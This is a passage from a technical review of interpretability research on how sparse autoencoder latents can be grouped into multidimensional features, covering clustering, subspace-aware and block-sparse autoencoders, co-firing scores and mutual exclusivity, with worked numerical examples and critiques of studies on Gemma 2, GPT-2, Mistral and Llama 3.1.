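This is a qualified success for the criterion. The clustering used no labels, but Levinson needed the true belief states to match clusters to processes, and the scores come from the best settings in a sweep. The transformer also mixed the processes together. The projection that best displayed each process also separated the tokens of at least one other process, contrary to the assumption that different features have nearly perpendicular subspaces. Copying a cluster from one sequence to another might therefore transfer parts of several belief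 states. The toy model is well suited to testing this, because the correct effect of each swap is known, but Levinson reports no interventions on it.

### Thirteen clusters in Gemma 2 9B

For a real language model, Levinson used a public SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with 16,384 latents, about 68 of which are active per token. To make the clustering less dependent on its starting guess, Levinson initialized it with widely spread decoder directions selected by a matrix decomposition. Levinson ran it once with 512 clusters and once with 768, then fitted simplexes to the clusters' activity on web text.

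Thirteen clusters, each with 4 to 26 latents, looked enough like simplexes to examine further. Eleven had three corners and two had four. A language model described the corners from sample texts, mostly by grammar or style, such as generic, specific and anaphoric reference.

A triangular cloud doesn't prove that the model represents a mixture. Separate latents could each cover their own part of the triangle, and one latent might already contain all the predictive information. Levinson therefore took the 50 next tokens whose probability varied most and predicted their log-probabilities from each point's position in the simplex. The cloud passed if position predicted them significantly better than the best individual latent did. Levinson ran this test separately on points near the corners and points in the interior.

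As a control, Levinson assigned latents to clusters at random, keeping the same distribution of sizes. Three random clusters passed the geometric screening and went through the remaining tests.

| Cluster | Latents | Better than best latent near corners | Better than best latent in interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | Yes | Yes | Not eligible |
| 512_229 | 22 | Yes | Yes | Not eligible |
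| 512_471 | 10 | No | Yes | Not eligible |
| 512_504 | 22 | No | Yes | Not eligible |
| 768_596 | 6 | Yes | No | 0.419 |
| Three random clusters | 17, 47 and 51 | No | No | 0.272, 0.150 and 0.358 |

Five of the 13 real clusters passed at least one test, and none of the three random ones did. (The caption of Levinson's results table mentions a random cluster that passed in the interior, but neither the results nor the text include one.) This difference is not decisive, partly because there were so few random clusters. If five of the 16 clusters passed for reasons unrelated to how they were formed, all three random ones would fail about 29% of the time. Two of the random clusters were also much larger than any of the real ones, and in a larger cluster the simplex has to outperform more individual latents.

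A cluster can pass without representing a belief state, because a position in a triangle contains two independent numbers and a single latent contains only one. Levinson acknowledges that cluster 512_181 may combine several overlapping distinctions. A cluster can also fail because each value has its own latent. That would count against treating the cluster as a mixture, but it could still be used as a variable with discrete values.

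Levinson tested clusters by intervention, using steering. For each pair of corners, the edit pushed the activation towards the target corner at 1, 5 or 20 times the direction's normal scale. Another language model judged whether the continuation fitted the target corner's description. The judge could recognise the descriptions well enough in ordinary text for only eight clusters, including just one of the five that had passed the predictive test.

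That cluster, 768_596, had the highest steering score, 0.419, at 20 times the normal scale. Its corners supposedly represent third-, first- and second-person text, but the descriptions of its individual latents make this doubtful. A different latent supplies at least 97% of the cluster's activity at each corner, and the automatic labels for these three latents refer to code, charitable donations and conversational phrases. The judge also recognised the second-person corner in only about 7% of ordinary examples. The best random cluster outscored every real cluster except 768_596.

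Levinson calls the evidence correlational or weakly causal. No experiment copied a whole cluster's activations at their natural levels from one text to another, so none of the 13 clusters has undergone an interchange test.

### Why one feature needs many latents

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) explains mathematically why SAEs break multidimensional features into pieces. Like Engels and colleagues, Dalili and Mahdavi assume that features occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, but their main results concern one feature on its own.

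The first argument counts the decoder directions needed to cover the feature. Suppose the feature has d dimensions and always adds a vector of length t. An SAE may use at most k latents for it at once and must reproduce every possible vector to within an error ε. Any k directions span at most k dimensions, and the vectors within ε of that span form a thin band on the sphere of radius t. The band covers a share of the sphere at most proportional to (ε/t)^(d−k). A dictionary of N directions offers at most kN^k choices of up to k latents, so the bands can cover the feature only if

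$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}, \qquad k < d,$$

where C does not depend on ε.

If an SAE represents a circle with one active latent at a time, keeping the error within 10% requires a decoder direction within 5.7 degrees of every point. This takes 32 latents when activations can't be negative, as in a standard SAE. Halving the error roughly doubles the number of latents for a circle and quadruples it for a sphere in three dimensions. If two latents can be active at once, four latents can reproduce the circle exactly, one at each end of two perpendicular axes.

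The bound assumes that the feature fills at least a small continuous patch of the sphere. A variable with only seven exact positions doesn't, so it needs at most seven latents, however small the permitted error. Real weekday activations vary around their average positions, so they fall between these two cases.

This doesn't explain why an SAE would use fewer latents at once than the feature has dimensions. The second argument is that the penalty on total activation causes this. Suppose an activation of length t lies halfway between two perpendicular decoder directions. Reproducing it with those two latents takes 0.71t from each, for a total of 1.41t. A single latent pointing in the activation's direction needs only t, so adding this latent reduces the penalty without losing accuracy.

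For the proof, Dalili and Mahdavi fix the decoder D and give every feature vector h the activations that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|h - Da\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |a_j|.$$

If the decoder has exactly one direction per axis, the penalty makes each sufficiently active latent fall short by λ. Together, these shortfalls produce an error of length λ√d along a diagonal. Activating a new latent is worthwhile when the dot product of its direction with the error exceeds λ, which is true of a latent on the diagonal when d ≥ 2. Repeating the argument suggests a dictionary in which every vector is within an angle of about λ/t of some latent's direction, which requires on the order of (t/λ)^(d−1) latents.

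The theorem is narrower, and assumes that the feature's direction is uniform over the sphere, that the penalty is small relative to t and that the SAE has a spare latent. Under these conditions, a continuous rotation of the spare latent leads from the axis solution to a lower loss. But the loss stays flat for the first part of the rotation, so gradient descent may not start it. Dalili and Mahdavi present the result as an explanation for the dilution that Bhalla and colleagues observed, but the theorem doesn't prove that training ends with one latent per patch.

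Their own experiment with TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty, shows when the number of latents grows. They created 256 artificial features with 1 to 16 dimensions, added four at a time, and counted the latents that accounted for 90% of each feature's reconstruction.

| Dimensions of the feature | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per feature, 64 active at once | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
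| Latents per feature, 32 active at once | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |

In most cases the SAE used about two latents per dimension, enough for both ends of each axis. The number rose sharply only for the largest features with the tighter limit, as expected from the covering bound. An SAE therefore doesn't always split a multidimensional feature into narrow patches, and a method that groups latents after training has to handle both arrangements.

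Dalili and Mahdavi also looked for redundancy in the published SAEs for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They grouped latents by spectral clustering for GPT-2 and by the 0.5 cosine threshold for Mistral, and kept clusters with more than three latents. For each cluster, they divided the number of latents by the number of principal components needed to explain 80% of the variation among the decoder directions. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral.

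These ratios are modest. Because the calculation ignores the last 20% of the variation, even ten perpendicular directions would have a ratio of 1.25. Seven directions around a flat circle would have a ratio of 3.5. The typical cluster has some shared structure, but much less than an ideal weekday circle. Clustering by angle also made some redundancy likely, and Dalili and Mahdavi give no ratio for random clusters.

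### Learning groups during training

The Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) instead makes grouping part of training. It divides the dictionary into groups of r latents. The encoder computes a vector of r numbers for each group, and SASA keeps the s groups with the longest vectors and sets the rest to zero. Because this limit counts groups rather than individual latents, all r numbers in an active group can be nonzero, and each can be positive or negative. A further penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than necessary.

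Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution places a single feature of at most r dimensions entirely in one group, provided that only one group is active at a time and the dimension penalty is small enough. The solution determines the subspace but not the axes within it, so a SASA group for weekdays would have no particular latent for Monday, and an interchange intervention would copy all r values together.

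They compared SASA with three kinds of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, giving each about 24,600 decoder directions and the same training data. With 120 active latents, a single six-latent SASA group could identify which member of a concept family was present with 86.2% accuracy, averaged over ten families. Up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE achieved 68.9%. SASA also had fewer gaps, where the latents or groups that normally detect a family did not activate on one of its members. Its gap rate was 10.9%, compared with 25.0% for the best alternative.

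SASA's reconstructions were less faithful than those of ordinary SAEs. Dalili and Mahdavi measured how much of GPT-2's predictive performance survived when a reconstruction replaced the original activation. With half as many decoder directions and 30 active latents, SASA preserved 95.8%, compared with about 98.7% for the ordinary SAEs.

The group size also has to be chosen in advance, and no single size was best. In the same setting, using groups of two instead of six lowered SASA's average error on a first-letter version of the gap test from 14.9% to 7.7%, but raised it for concept families from 7.9% to 19.3%. The dimension penalty helped only in part. In a test on artificial data, it reduced the average number of dimensions used by groups representing one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2.

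A large group of features can combine several variables. One GPT-2 group responded to days, months, years and seasons, so copying it could change the year along with the day. The months in this group formed a circle only after Dalili and Mahdavi fitted a projection using the correct calendar order.

They also ran interventions on Mistral 7B, using prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". At the first "Monday", they removed everything in the subspace of the group that best detected weekdays, and did the same for months. They then measured the total probability Mistral gave to weekday or month names as the next word.

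| Subspace removed | Probability of any month | Probability of any weekday |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Selected group | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Other groups used as controls | 84.7–85.9% | 88.1–88.9% |
| Random subspace | 86.1% | 90.0% |

The controls make this strong evidence that the groups matter for these predictions. Adding the groups' average vectors also worked. When an unrelated noun such as "lamp" replaced the day, adding the weekday vector at its normal strength raised the probability of a weekday from 5.0% to 52.0%, and doubling its strength raised it to 80.1%. But this probability is summed over all seven names, so it doesn't show whether the model predicted the right one. The experiments show that the group helps the model predict that some weekday comes next, but they did not test whether copying it from a Thursday prompt would change "Monday" to "Thursday".

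Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, developed a closely related method, the block-sparse featurizer, mainly for vision models. On artificial sums of lines, circles and other shapes, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for single latents of a TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues chose the block size that gave the most compact overall description of the activations, because reconstruction error alone favours larger blocks. The concepts they recovered typically had two to four dimensions.

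Training in blocks does not always keep a variable in one block. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) trained ten block-sparse featurizers on artificial data, changing only the random starting point, and found that some curved features split across two blocks in some runs but not others. Three-dimensional blocks also absorbed up to three unrelated one-dimensional features. They also tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but none of their four training rules sorted the features into blocks of the right size. Making overlapping blocks compete for selection reduced the splitting and raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

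Jerpelea and Ananthram also compared blocks with groups formed after training by two methods, both based on the activity of an ordinary SAE's latents. When features occurred independently, blocks recovered 77% of the variance, while the two grouping methods recovered 65% and 60%. When some features tended to occur together, the blocks were unaffected, but the grouping methods fell to 59% and 41% respectively. They attribute the drop to groups that merged different features because those features were active at the same time.

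## Clustering by co-firing: feature families, lobes and ambiguous words

Grouping by co-activation, or co-firing, links latents that are active together more often than expected from their separate firing rates, without using decoder directions. Its main risk, as in Jerpelea and Ananthram's comparison, is merging different features that tend to occur together.

### Scoring a pair of latents

Every co-firing score starts from a two-by-two table of token counts. Suppose latents i and j are each active on 100 tokens of a 10,000-token text, and are active together on 50.

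| | j active | j inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| i active | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| i inactive | 50 | 9,850 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

If the two latents were independent, they would both be active on about one token (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01). In the notation used here, n₁₁ is the number of tokens with both active, n₁₀ and n₀₁ are the numbers with only one active, and n₀₀ is the number with neither. The totals for each latent are n_i and n_j, and N is the total number of tokens.

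In this notation, the Jaccard similarity is

$$J = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11} + n_{10} + n_{01}} = \frac{50}{150} = 0.33.$$

The phi coefficient is the ordinary Pearson correlation between two lists of zeros and ones:

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11} n_{00} - n_{10} n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_i (N - n_i)\, n_j (N - n_j)}} = \frac{50 \times 9{,}850 - 50 \times 50}{100 \times 9{,}900} = 0.49.$$

It is 1 for latents that are always active together, 0 for independent ones and negative for latents that avoid each other. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio between the observed and expected number of coincidences:

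$$PMI = \log_2 \frac{N\, n_{11}}{n_i\, n_j} = \log_2 50 = 5.6 \text{ bits}.$$

The three scores can rank pairs very differently, as some invented cases show.

| Pair | i active | j active | Both | Jaccard | Phi | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pair above | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 5.6 |
| Two very common, independent latents | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Two very rare latents that coincide once | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 9.3 |
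| A country and its continent | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Monday and Thursday | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 | −∞ |

Jaccard does not correct for chance, so two unrelated latents that are each active on half the tokens score as high as the strongly linked pair in the first row. PMI favours rare latents, and a single coincidence between two of them gets the highest score in the table. A common remedy is normalised PMI, which divides PMI by its largest possible value, −log₂(n₁₁/N). It is 0.74 for the first pair and 0.70 for the rare one.

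Phi is a compromise, but it still depends on firing rates. If one latent is active on 100 tokens, all of them among the 200 where a second latent is active, their phi is 0.70. If the second is instead active on 1,000 tokens, including the same 100, phi falls to 0.30. *MetaSAEs* (2026) uses phi to compare SAEs on the grounds that changes in firing rates alone cannot move it, which is true of independent latents, whose phi is zero at any rate, but not when one latent is active only where another is.

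Whether two features count as co-firing also depends on the unit of text. If an article mentions Monday in one sentence and Thursday in the next, the features for those days co-fire when the unit is a paragraph or a document, but not when it is a token. The main studies of co-firing each use a different unit.

### Families of latents in scientific abstracts

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the largest unit, a whole abstract. They trained TopK SAEs on text embeddings of the abstracts of about 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 machine learning papers. A text embedding is a single vector that summarises a text for use in search, so each latent was either active or inactive on an abstract as a whole.

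They first discarded every latent whose automatic label did not predict its activity well. For each remaining pair, they counted the abstracts on which both latents were active and divided by the first latent's total:

$$C^{norm}_{ij} = \frac{n_{11}}{n_i}.$$

This is the share of latent i's abstracts on which j is also active, so it depends on which latent is i. For the country and continent in the table, it is 1 when i is the country and 0.1 when i is the continent.

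They removed links below 0.1 and built a maximum spanning tree, which keeps the strongest links that connect the latents without forming a loop. They then pointed each remaining link from the more frequently active latent to the less frequent one. A family consists of a parent, which is a latent with no incoming link, and every latent reachable from it. To find smaller and overlapping families, they deleted the parents, rebuilt the tree and repeated the process, for three rounds in total. Finally, they merged families that shared more than 60% of their combined members.

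Suppose a latent for galaxies is active on 1,000 abstracts. A latent for spiral galaxies is active on 200 of these and one for dwarf galaxies on 150, with 8 abstracts in both groups. Only 4% of the spiral abstracts and 5% of the dwarf abstracts activate the other latent, so the two narrow latents are not directly linked. But both link strongly to the general latent, so all three form a family. Co-firing can therefore group near-exclusive latents if the SAE has a broader latent that is active with each of them.

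Real families often had this shape. In astronomy, a parent and child typically fired together 7 to 12 times as often as two children did. In machine learning the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5, so in some of those families the children fired together nearly as often as they fired with the parent.

The topics in a hierarchy can overlap, so they are not a set of mutually exclusive values. One astronomy family, about machine learning, included latents for deep learning, artificial neural networks, transformers, Gaussian processes and regression analysis. A transformer is a neural network, and one paper can use both a transformer and regression. A causal variable that had to take exactly one of these values would not fit the abstracts.

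The interpretability test could not detect this problem, because a broad description such as "machine learning methods" can score well whether a family's members are alternatives, subtopics or aspects of one study. O'Neill and colleagues gave GPT-4o the labels of a family's members and asked for one description of the whole. GPT-4o then used this description to predict whether unseen abstracts would activate the family. The typical F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that were correct with the share of activating abstracts that were found, was 0.80 to 0.86 in astronomy and 0.73 to 0.80 in machine learning. But between 23% and 41% of latents, depending on the SAE, belonged to a family that passed a stricter standard for a clean description. The lowest-scoring families appeared mostly spurious.

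O'Neill and colleagues also plotted the families with the projection that had revealed the weekday circle in GPT-2, but found no circles or other irreducible shapes. Abstracts that activated only one feature in a family formed straight lines. The researchers concluded that the families were better described as linear subspaces.

O'Neill and colleagues then looked for similar groups in the decoder matrix. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) had found two clusters by decomposing an SAE's weights into singular vectors and reordering them to expose separate blocks. About a quarter of the latents lay mostly in a subspace with a quarter of the dimensions, and responded to a narrower range of vocabulary. O'Neill's team repeated the procedure on their own SAEs, tried a second way of reordering the matrix, and found no meaningful clusters.

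Their co-firing counts, by contrast, were 1.8 to 8.4 times as high within families as outside them. So for these SAEs, co-firing revealed groups that this procedure did not find in the decoder matrix. But the procedure is designed to find large blocks of latents in separate subspaces, and it could easily miss a small group of neighbouring latents, such as those for the seven days of the week.

O'Neill and colleagues also tested the families with a mild intervention. They raised or lowered latents in the embedding of a search query, retrieved new papers, and asked a language model which concept had become more or less prominent. Changing a whole family worked about as well as changing one latent, but only lowering a family beat the baseline, in which a language model rewrote the query in words. The researchers suggest that strengthening a general concept may not require activating all its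 narrower latents. Raising every member by the same amount would also be the wrong test of a variable, since it adds the concepts of both spiral and dwarf galaxies to the query at once.

### Lobes in Gemma 2

In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2025, first released in 2024), Li, Michaud and colleagues asked whether latents that are active together also have similar directions. They ran Gemma 2 2B on 50,000 documents, using an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 12. They counted two latents as co-firing if both had activations above 1 anywhere in the same 256-token block. Spectral clustering on scores computed from these counts divided the latents into groups they call lobes, by analogy with the brain.

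They compared five scores: Jaccard, phi, Dice, overlap and simple matching. The Dice coefficient, 2n₁₁/(n_i + n_j), always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard. The overlap coefficient divides n₁₁ by the smaller of the two totals, so it is 1 whenever one latent is active only where a broader one is. The simple matching coefficient, (n₁₁ + n₀₀)/N, also counts cases where both latents are inactive. In the invented table, it is 0.99 for the first pair and 0.98 for Monday and Thursday, because sparse latents are nearly always both inactive.

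With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. The code and mathematics lobe appeared with all five scores.

Li and colleagues tested the link between co-firing and decoder direction in two ways. First, they clustered the latents again by the cosine between decoder directions and measured how well the two partitions agreed using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical partitions. Second, they trained a logistic regression to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction and scored it on the 20% of latents held out from training. Phi gave the closest match in both tests.

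For comparison, they shuffled the cluster labels in the first test and replaced the decoder directions with random ones in the second. The real results exceeded these baselines by 954 and 74 standard deviations respectively, so chance is not a credible explanation. But these figures don't measure the strength of the link, because with thousands of latents even a modest association can lie very far from chance.

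Because decoder direction and co-firing are related across the dictionary, a cluster that appears under both is weaker evidence for a group than it would be if the two measures were independent. We would expect some agreement for any group of latents that fire on similar texts.

The lobes are far too large to be causal variables. With three lobes, each contains thousands of latents on average, and copying one between prompts would replace much of what the model represents about the text. Measuring co-firing over 256-token blocks also tends to group features by shared subject matter. A weekly timetable could link the features for Monday and Thursday, but it would also link both to features for times, room numbers and anything else common in timetables.

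### Scales, senses and a weekday hub

In a 2024 study of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often pairs of latents fired on the same token. They ignored weak activations, usually those below 1.5. They scored each pair by Jaccard similarity, partly because some latents were active on very many tokens.

The resulting graph had too many weak links to split into useful groups, so Clarke and colleagues raised the minimum Jaccard score until the largest connected group had at most 200 latents. Most latents then had no links, and the rest formed small groups. To examine these groups, the researchers collected texts that activated them and plotted the member latents' activations along their principal components.

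A group of latents in layer 12 of Gemma 2 was active on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. The first latent was active in all of these phrases and responded most clearly to "one of". The second indicated one of a stated number, the third "some of", and the fourth "all of". When the third and fourth were active together, the phrase was usually in between, such as "most of". Phrases like "many of" activated the "some of" latent more strongly, while "almost all of" activated the "all of" latent more strongly.

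This could plausibly encode a variable, the proportion of a set, whose value depends on the relative strengths of latents that are active together. It may also depend on how the SAE divides up the activation. A sparser SAE for the same layer, with about 22 latents active per token instead of about 80, had a similar group but separated the categories more sharply.

A group of five latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 covered different senses of "how". Some responded to degree ("how difficult this issue is"), others to manner, and others to questions such as "how did you guys meet?". Clear examples mainly activated the latents for one sense. Phrases such as "how I train you", which could begin a statement or be part of a question, activated several. In Gemma 2, three latents for a possessive apostrophe similarly separated named people or groups, generic people such as "the sellers", and objects, with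 mixtures in between.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that such mixtures may represent the model's uncertainty between readings. This is possible, but the activations do not establish it, because the SAE will tend to use both latents to reconstruct any activation that lies between their decoder directions, whatever the cause. A better test would be to copy a mixture into an unambiguous sentence and check whether the continuation becomes divided between the readings. Clarke and colleagues leave the relation between co-firing and causal effects to future work.

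The weekdays reappeared as a group of eight latents in layer 0 of GPT-2. Seven were each specific to one day, and the eighth was a hub linked to the rest. The days formed a ring, in order, in the second and third principal components, as Engels and colleagues had found. The hub looked like another Tuesday latent when examined alone, but when active with a day's latent, it indicated that the day's name had no space before it. GPT-2 makes this distinction because "Monday" and " Monday" are separate tokens.

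The hub connects the day latents into one group. For example, if each day occurs 100 times, 20 of them without a space, the hub is active on those 140 tokens. It shares 20 with the Monday latent, for a Jaccard score of 20/220, or 0.09. Two day latents, such as Monday and Thursday, have a score of zero, so without the hub all seven would be isolated.

The hub helps identify the group but should be left out of the swap, because copying all eight latents would transfer the spacing along with the day. This would be the same mistake as including the capital-letters latent in the first example. Other groups in the same layer had hubs that distinguished "-ise" from "-ize" spellings, words in "-ist" from words in "-ism", and singular from plural names for citizens of a country.

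Grouping through a hub also leaves gaps. GPT-2's SAE had a latent for May, but it had no links to other latents, so the corresponding group of months omitted it. In layer 0 of Gemma 2, a group for number words covered "two" to "ten" but omitted "one", only because the latent for "one" was rarely active with the others. Clarke and colleagues trained a probe to find a direction for number words, and the latent for "one" was closer to that direction than some members of the group were. As with a group that lacks its Thursday latent, swapping the months or numbers would fail for every pair that involves the missing value.

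In GPT-2, Clarke and colleagues compared SAEs with between 768 and 49,152 latents, and found that both the rate of co-firing and the average group size fell consistently as SAE size increased. The cap of 200 complicates the comparison of group sizes because it can set a different minimum score for each SAE, but it does not affect the fall in co-firing.

They propose that a small SAE may have to combine a latent for "red" with one for "circle", whereas a larger one can have a single latent for "red circle". They conclude that most latents are nearly independent and can be interpreted alone, but that a small fraction cannot, and that this matters most for small SAEs.

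Latents that are independent in this sense still need to be grouped, since a variable such as the day spans several of them. Larger SAEs therefore give co-firing methods less evidence for grouping, while producing more latents to group.

### Describing one input or listing its alternatives

The red circle example also shows the main difficulty. "Red" and "circle" are active together because they describe the same object, but they belong to different variables, colour and shape. "Red" and "blue" belong to the same variable but are rarely active together, because an object usually has only one colour.

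The same is true of a country and its continent. Suppose an SAE has latents for Japan, Canada, Asia and North America, and that the base prompt is about Toronto and the source prompt is about Tokyo. Co-firing groups Japan with Asia and Canada with North America, but the variable "country" requires grouping Japan with Canada, and "continent" requires grouping Asia with North America.

| Group copied from Tokyo to Toronto | Latents active afterwards |
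|---|---|
| Japan and Asia | Canada, North America, Japan, Asia |
| Japan and Canada | Japan, North America |
| Asia and North America | Canada, Asia |

Swapping the co-firing group leaves the old country and continent in place and adds new ones beside them. Merging both co-firing groups would let the swap replace the old values, but country and continent would always change together. Only the other two groups allow one answer to change while the other stays the same, as Chaudhary and Geiger's paired questions require.

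Better normalisation does not solve this. In the invented table, Monday and Thursday have the lowest score on all three measures. Their phi of −0.01 is the lowest possible for two latents with these firing rates, so complete exclusion is hard to distinguish from independence by phi. A pairwise score also mixes direct links with links through a third latent.

Full mutual information between two latents could in principle help, because it is positive whenever one latent's activity is informative about the other's, including when they exclude each other. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses a version of it, divided by the geometric mean of the two latents' entropies. This score is about 0.002 for the invented Monday and Thursday latents, compared with 0.31 for the first pair in the table. *Anatomy of Post-Training* keeps only the top 1% of pairs, so a pair with a score as low as Monday and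 Thursday's is unlikely to be included. It then divides the resulting graph into communities, which yields 814 clusters.

For many purposes, a description of the input is what is needed. *Anatomy of Post-Training* uses its clusters to analyse training data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) links latents in a driving model if their phi across 106,360 traffic scenes is at least 0.35, and describes each cluster by the scenes that activate it most. Grouping latents for related aspects of one scene is useful for this kind of analysis.

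Co-firing can also reflect the corpus more than the model. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of latents with high normalised PMI across documents but dissimilar labels, to find unexpected patterns in data. When they planted artificial texts in an ordinary collection, including Croatian texts full of emojis, the method recovered the link between the language and the emojis. In a sample of the Pile, a large public text collection, latents for questions and answers co-fired with latents for software because the Pile includes many pages from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Treating such a pair as one variable would capture a property of the website.

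Two latents can also score highly because they are near-duplicates. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) uses Jaccard similarity to check for redundant latents in SAEs for two image models. In one SAE, about 1,700 latents had a score above 0.5 with a close relative in the hierarchy, and some of these may be near-duplicates. Duplicates belong in the same group, because swapping only one would preserve part of the variable's old value, but they don't add a new value to the variable.

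The opposite error occurs when features occur together but their SAE latents don't fire together. *A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates this with four artificial features. An SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly when they occurred independently. But when a narrow feature occurred only in the presence of a broad one, the SAE merged the broad feature into the narrow one's latent and stopped activating the broad latent on those inputs. The sparsity penalty rewards this because fewer latents are active. A real example is a latent for words starting with S that stays inactive on "short" because the latent for "short" already includes that information.

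Suppose the broad feature is present on 2,500 of 10,000 tokens and the narrow one on 500 of those. The two features have a phi of 0.40. If the broad latent is inactive on all 500, the two latents have a phi of −0.11. A parent that should link the members of a family can therefore lose its link to any member that has absorbed it. Clarke and colleagues suspect something similar in the case of the missing latent for "one".

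### When a value needs several latents at once

Co-firing is the right signal when several latents active together represent a single value of the variable. The quantity group in Gemma 2 is the clearest case. For example, "many of" might activate the "some" latent at 3.0 and the "all" latent at 1.0, while "almost all of" does the reverse. Copying both activations from "almost all of" to "many of" would transfer the value exactly. Copying only the "all" activation would leave both latents at 3.0, which matches neither phrase and might mean "most of".

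Position in a web address may work the same way. Clarke and colleagues found five latents in GPT-2 that were active at different distances into the string after a social media address, such as the random-looking end of a shortened link. The latents' combined activations seemed to distinguish about ten positions. The researchers had not yet checked how accurately these activations predict position.

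Circular variables can also have this form. Suppose a circle is present on 200 of 10,000 tokens, with its points spread evenly around it, and four latents cover it, one at each end of two perpendicular axes. Each latent is active on the nearest half of the circle, or 100 tokens, and neighbouring latents are both active on a quarter of it, or 50 tokens. These are the numbers in the first table, so each neighbouring pair has a phi of 0.49, although their decoder directions have a cosine of zero. Opposite latents are never active together, but the links between neighbours connect all four.

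Bhalla and colleagues call the ideal case capture, where the same few latents span the variable's subspace and are active for every value. They did not find this in Llama 3.1 8B, where reconstructing a variable took, on average, many more latents than the variable had dimensions. They attribute this to dilution, in which many latents with overlapping ranges each respond to part of the variable. Some pairs in such a group co-fire and others exclude each other, so a score that links only co-firing latents tends to recover only part of the group.

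## Features that exclude one another: pairwise couplings in Llama 3.1

A token is rarely about both Monday and Thursday, so the latents for these days seldom fire together, and co-firing scores can't link them. A method could instead treat this mutual exclusivity as evidence that the latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues developed such a method and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B. But exclusivity alone is weak evidence, because rare latents seldom fire together whether or not they are related, and most latents that never fire together are unrelated.

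### How much text an absence needs

If two independent latents are each active on 1% of tokens, we expect both to be active on about 10 tokens in a text of 100,000 (100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01). The chance of no overlap is about e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000, so finding none is evidence that the latents are not independent. If each is active on only 0.1% of tokens, the expected overlap is 0.1 tokens, and independent latents would show no overlap about 90% of the time. At that rate, an expected overlap of 10 tokens requires a text of 10 million tokens.

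The number of comparisons makes this harder, because a dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs. If every pair were independent and had 10 expected co-activations, about 24,000 pairs would still never co-activate by chance. Reducing the expected number of such pairs to less than one would take about 20 expected co-activations per pair. With 64 latents active per token, the average latent fires on 0.2% of tokens, so two average latents need about five million tokens to reach 20 expected co-activations.

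Even with more text, two latents can exclude each other without representing values of the same variable. A latent for Monday and a latent for indentation in computer code may never activate together in a billion tokens, because they occur in different kinds of text. Their exclusion is real, but no variable has "Monday" and "indented line" as its values. Latents for Monday and Thursday differ from this pair because they occur in the same contexts and still exclude each other.

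Counting only relevant tokens makes mutual exclusivity easier to detect. In the earlier invented example, the Monday and Thursday latents were each active on 100 of 10,000 tokens, so they would co-occur about once by chance. Suppose that 700 of these tokens name a weekday. Within those 700, independent latents with the same totals would co-occur about 14 times (100 × 100 / 700), so zero co-occurrences would be strong evidence of exclusivity. The choice of tokens must not depend on the two latents, however. If we keep only tokens on which at least one of them is active, even independent latents will appear to exclude each other, because we have discarded the tokens on which both were inactive.

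### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues treat an activation as a sum of points, each lying on a low-dimensional shape, or manifold, that represents one concept. The manifold may be a line for temperature, a circle for weekdays or a curved surface for colours. An SAE can encode a manifold in three ways, each producing a different pattern of joint activity among features.

In capture, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on the shape. Formally, the group S must have no more latents than the shape's subspace has dimensions, and must satisfy

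$$\Big\|x_m - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x_m)\, d_i\Big\| \le \varepsilon$$

for every point x_m on the shape, where ε is the permitted error. The same latents are active throughout, and the value depends on their relative strengths. In shattering, each latent covers its own region, and moving along the shape switches one latent off and the next one on. In dilution, several latents are active at each point and the active set changes gradually, so the group mixes co-firing and exclusive pairs.

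The definition of capture doesn't perfectly fit ordinary SAEs. It allows a circle two latents because a circle lies in a plane, but SAE activations can't be negative, so two latents can reach only part of that plane. Covering a whole circle around the origin takes at least three. With four latents at the ends of two perpendicular axes, as in an earlier example, opposite latents are never active together. The most compact encoding of a circle can therefore include exclusive pairs too.

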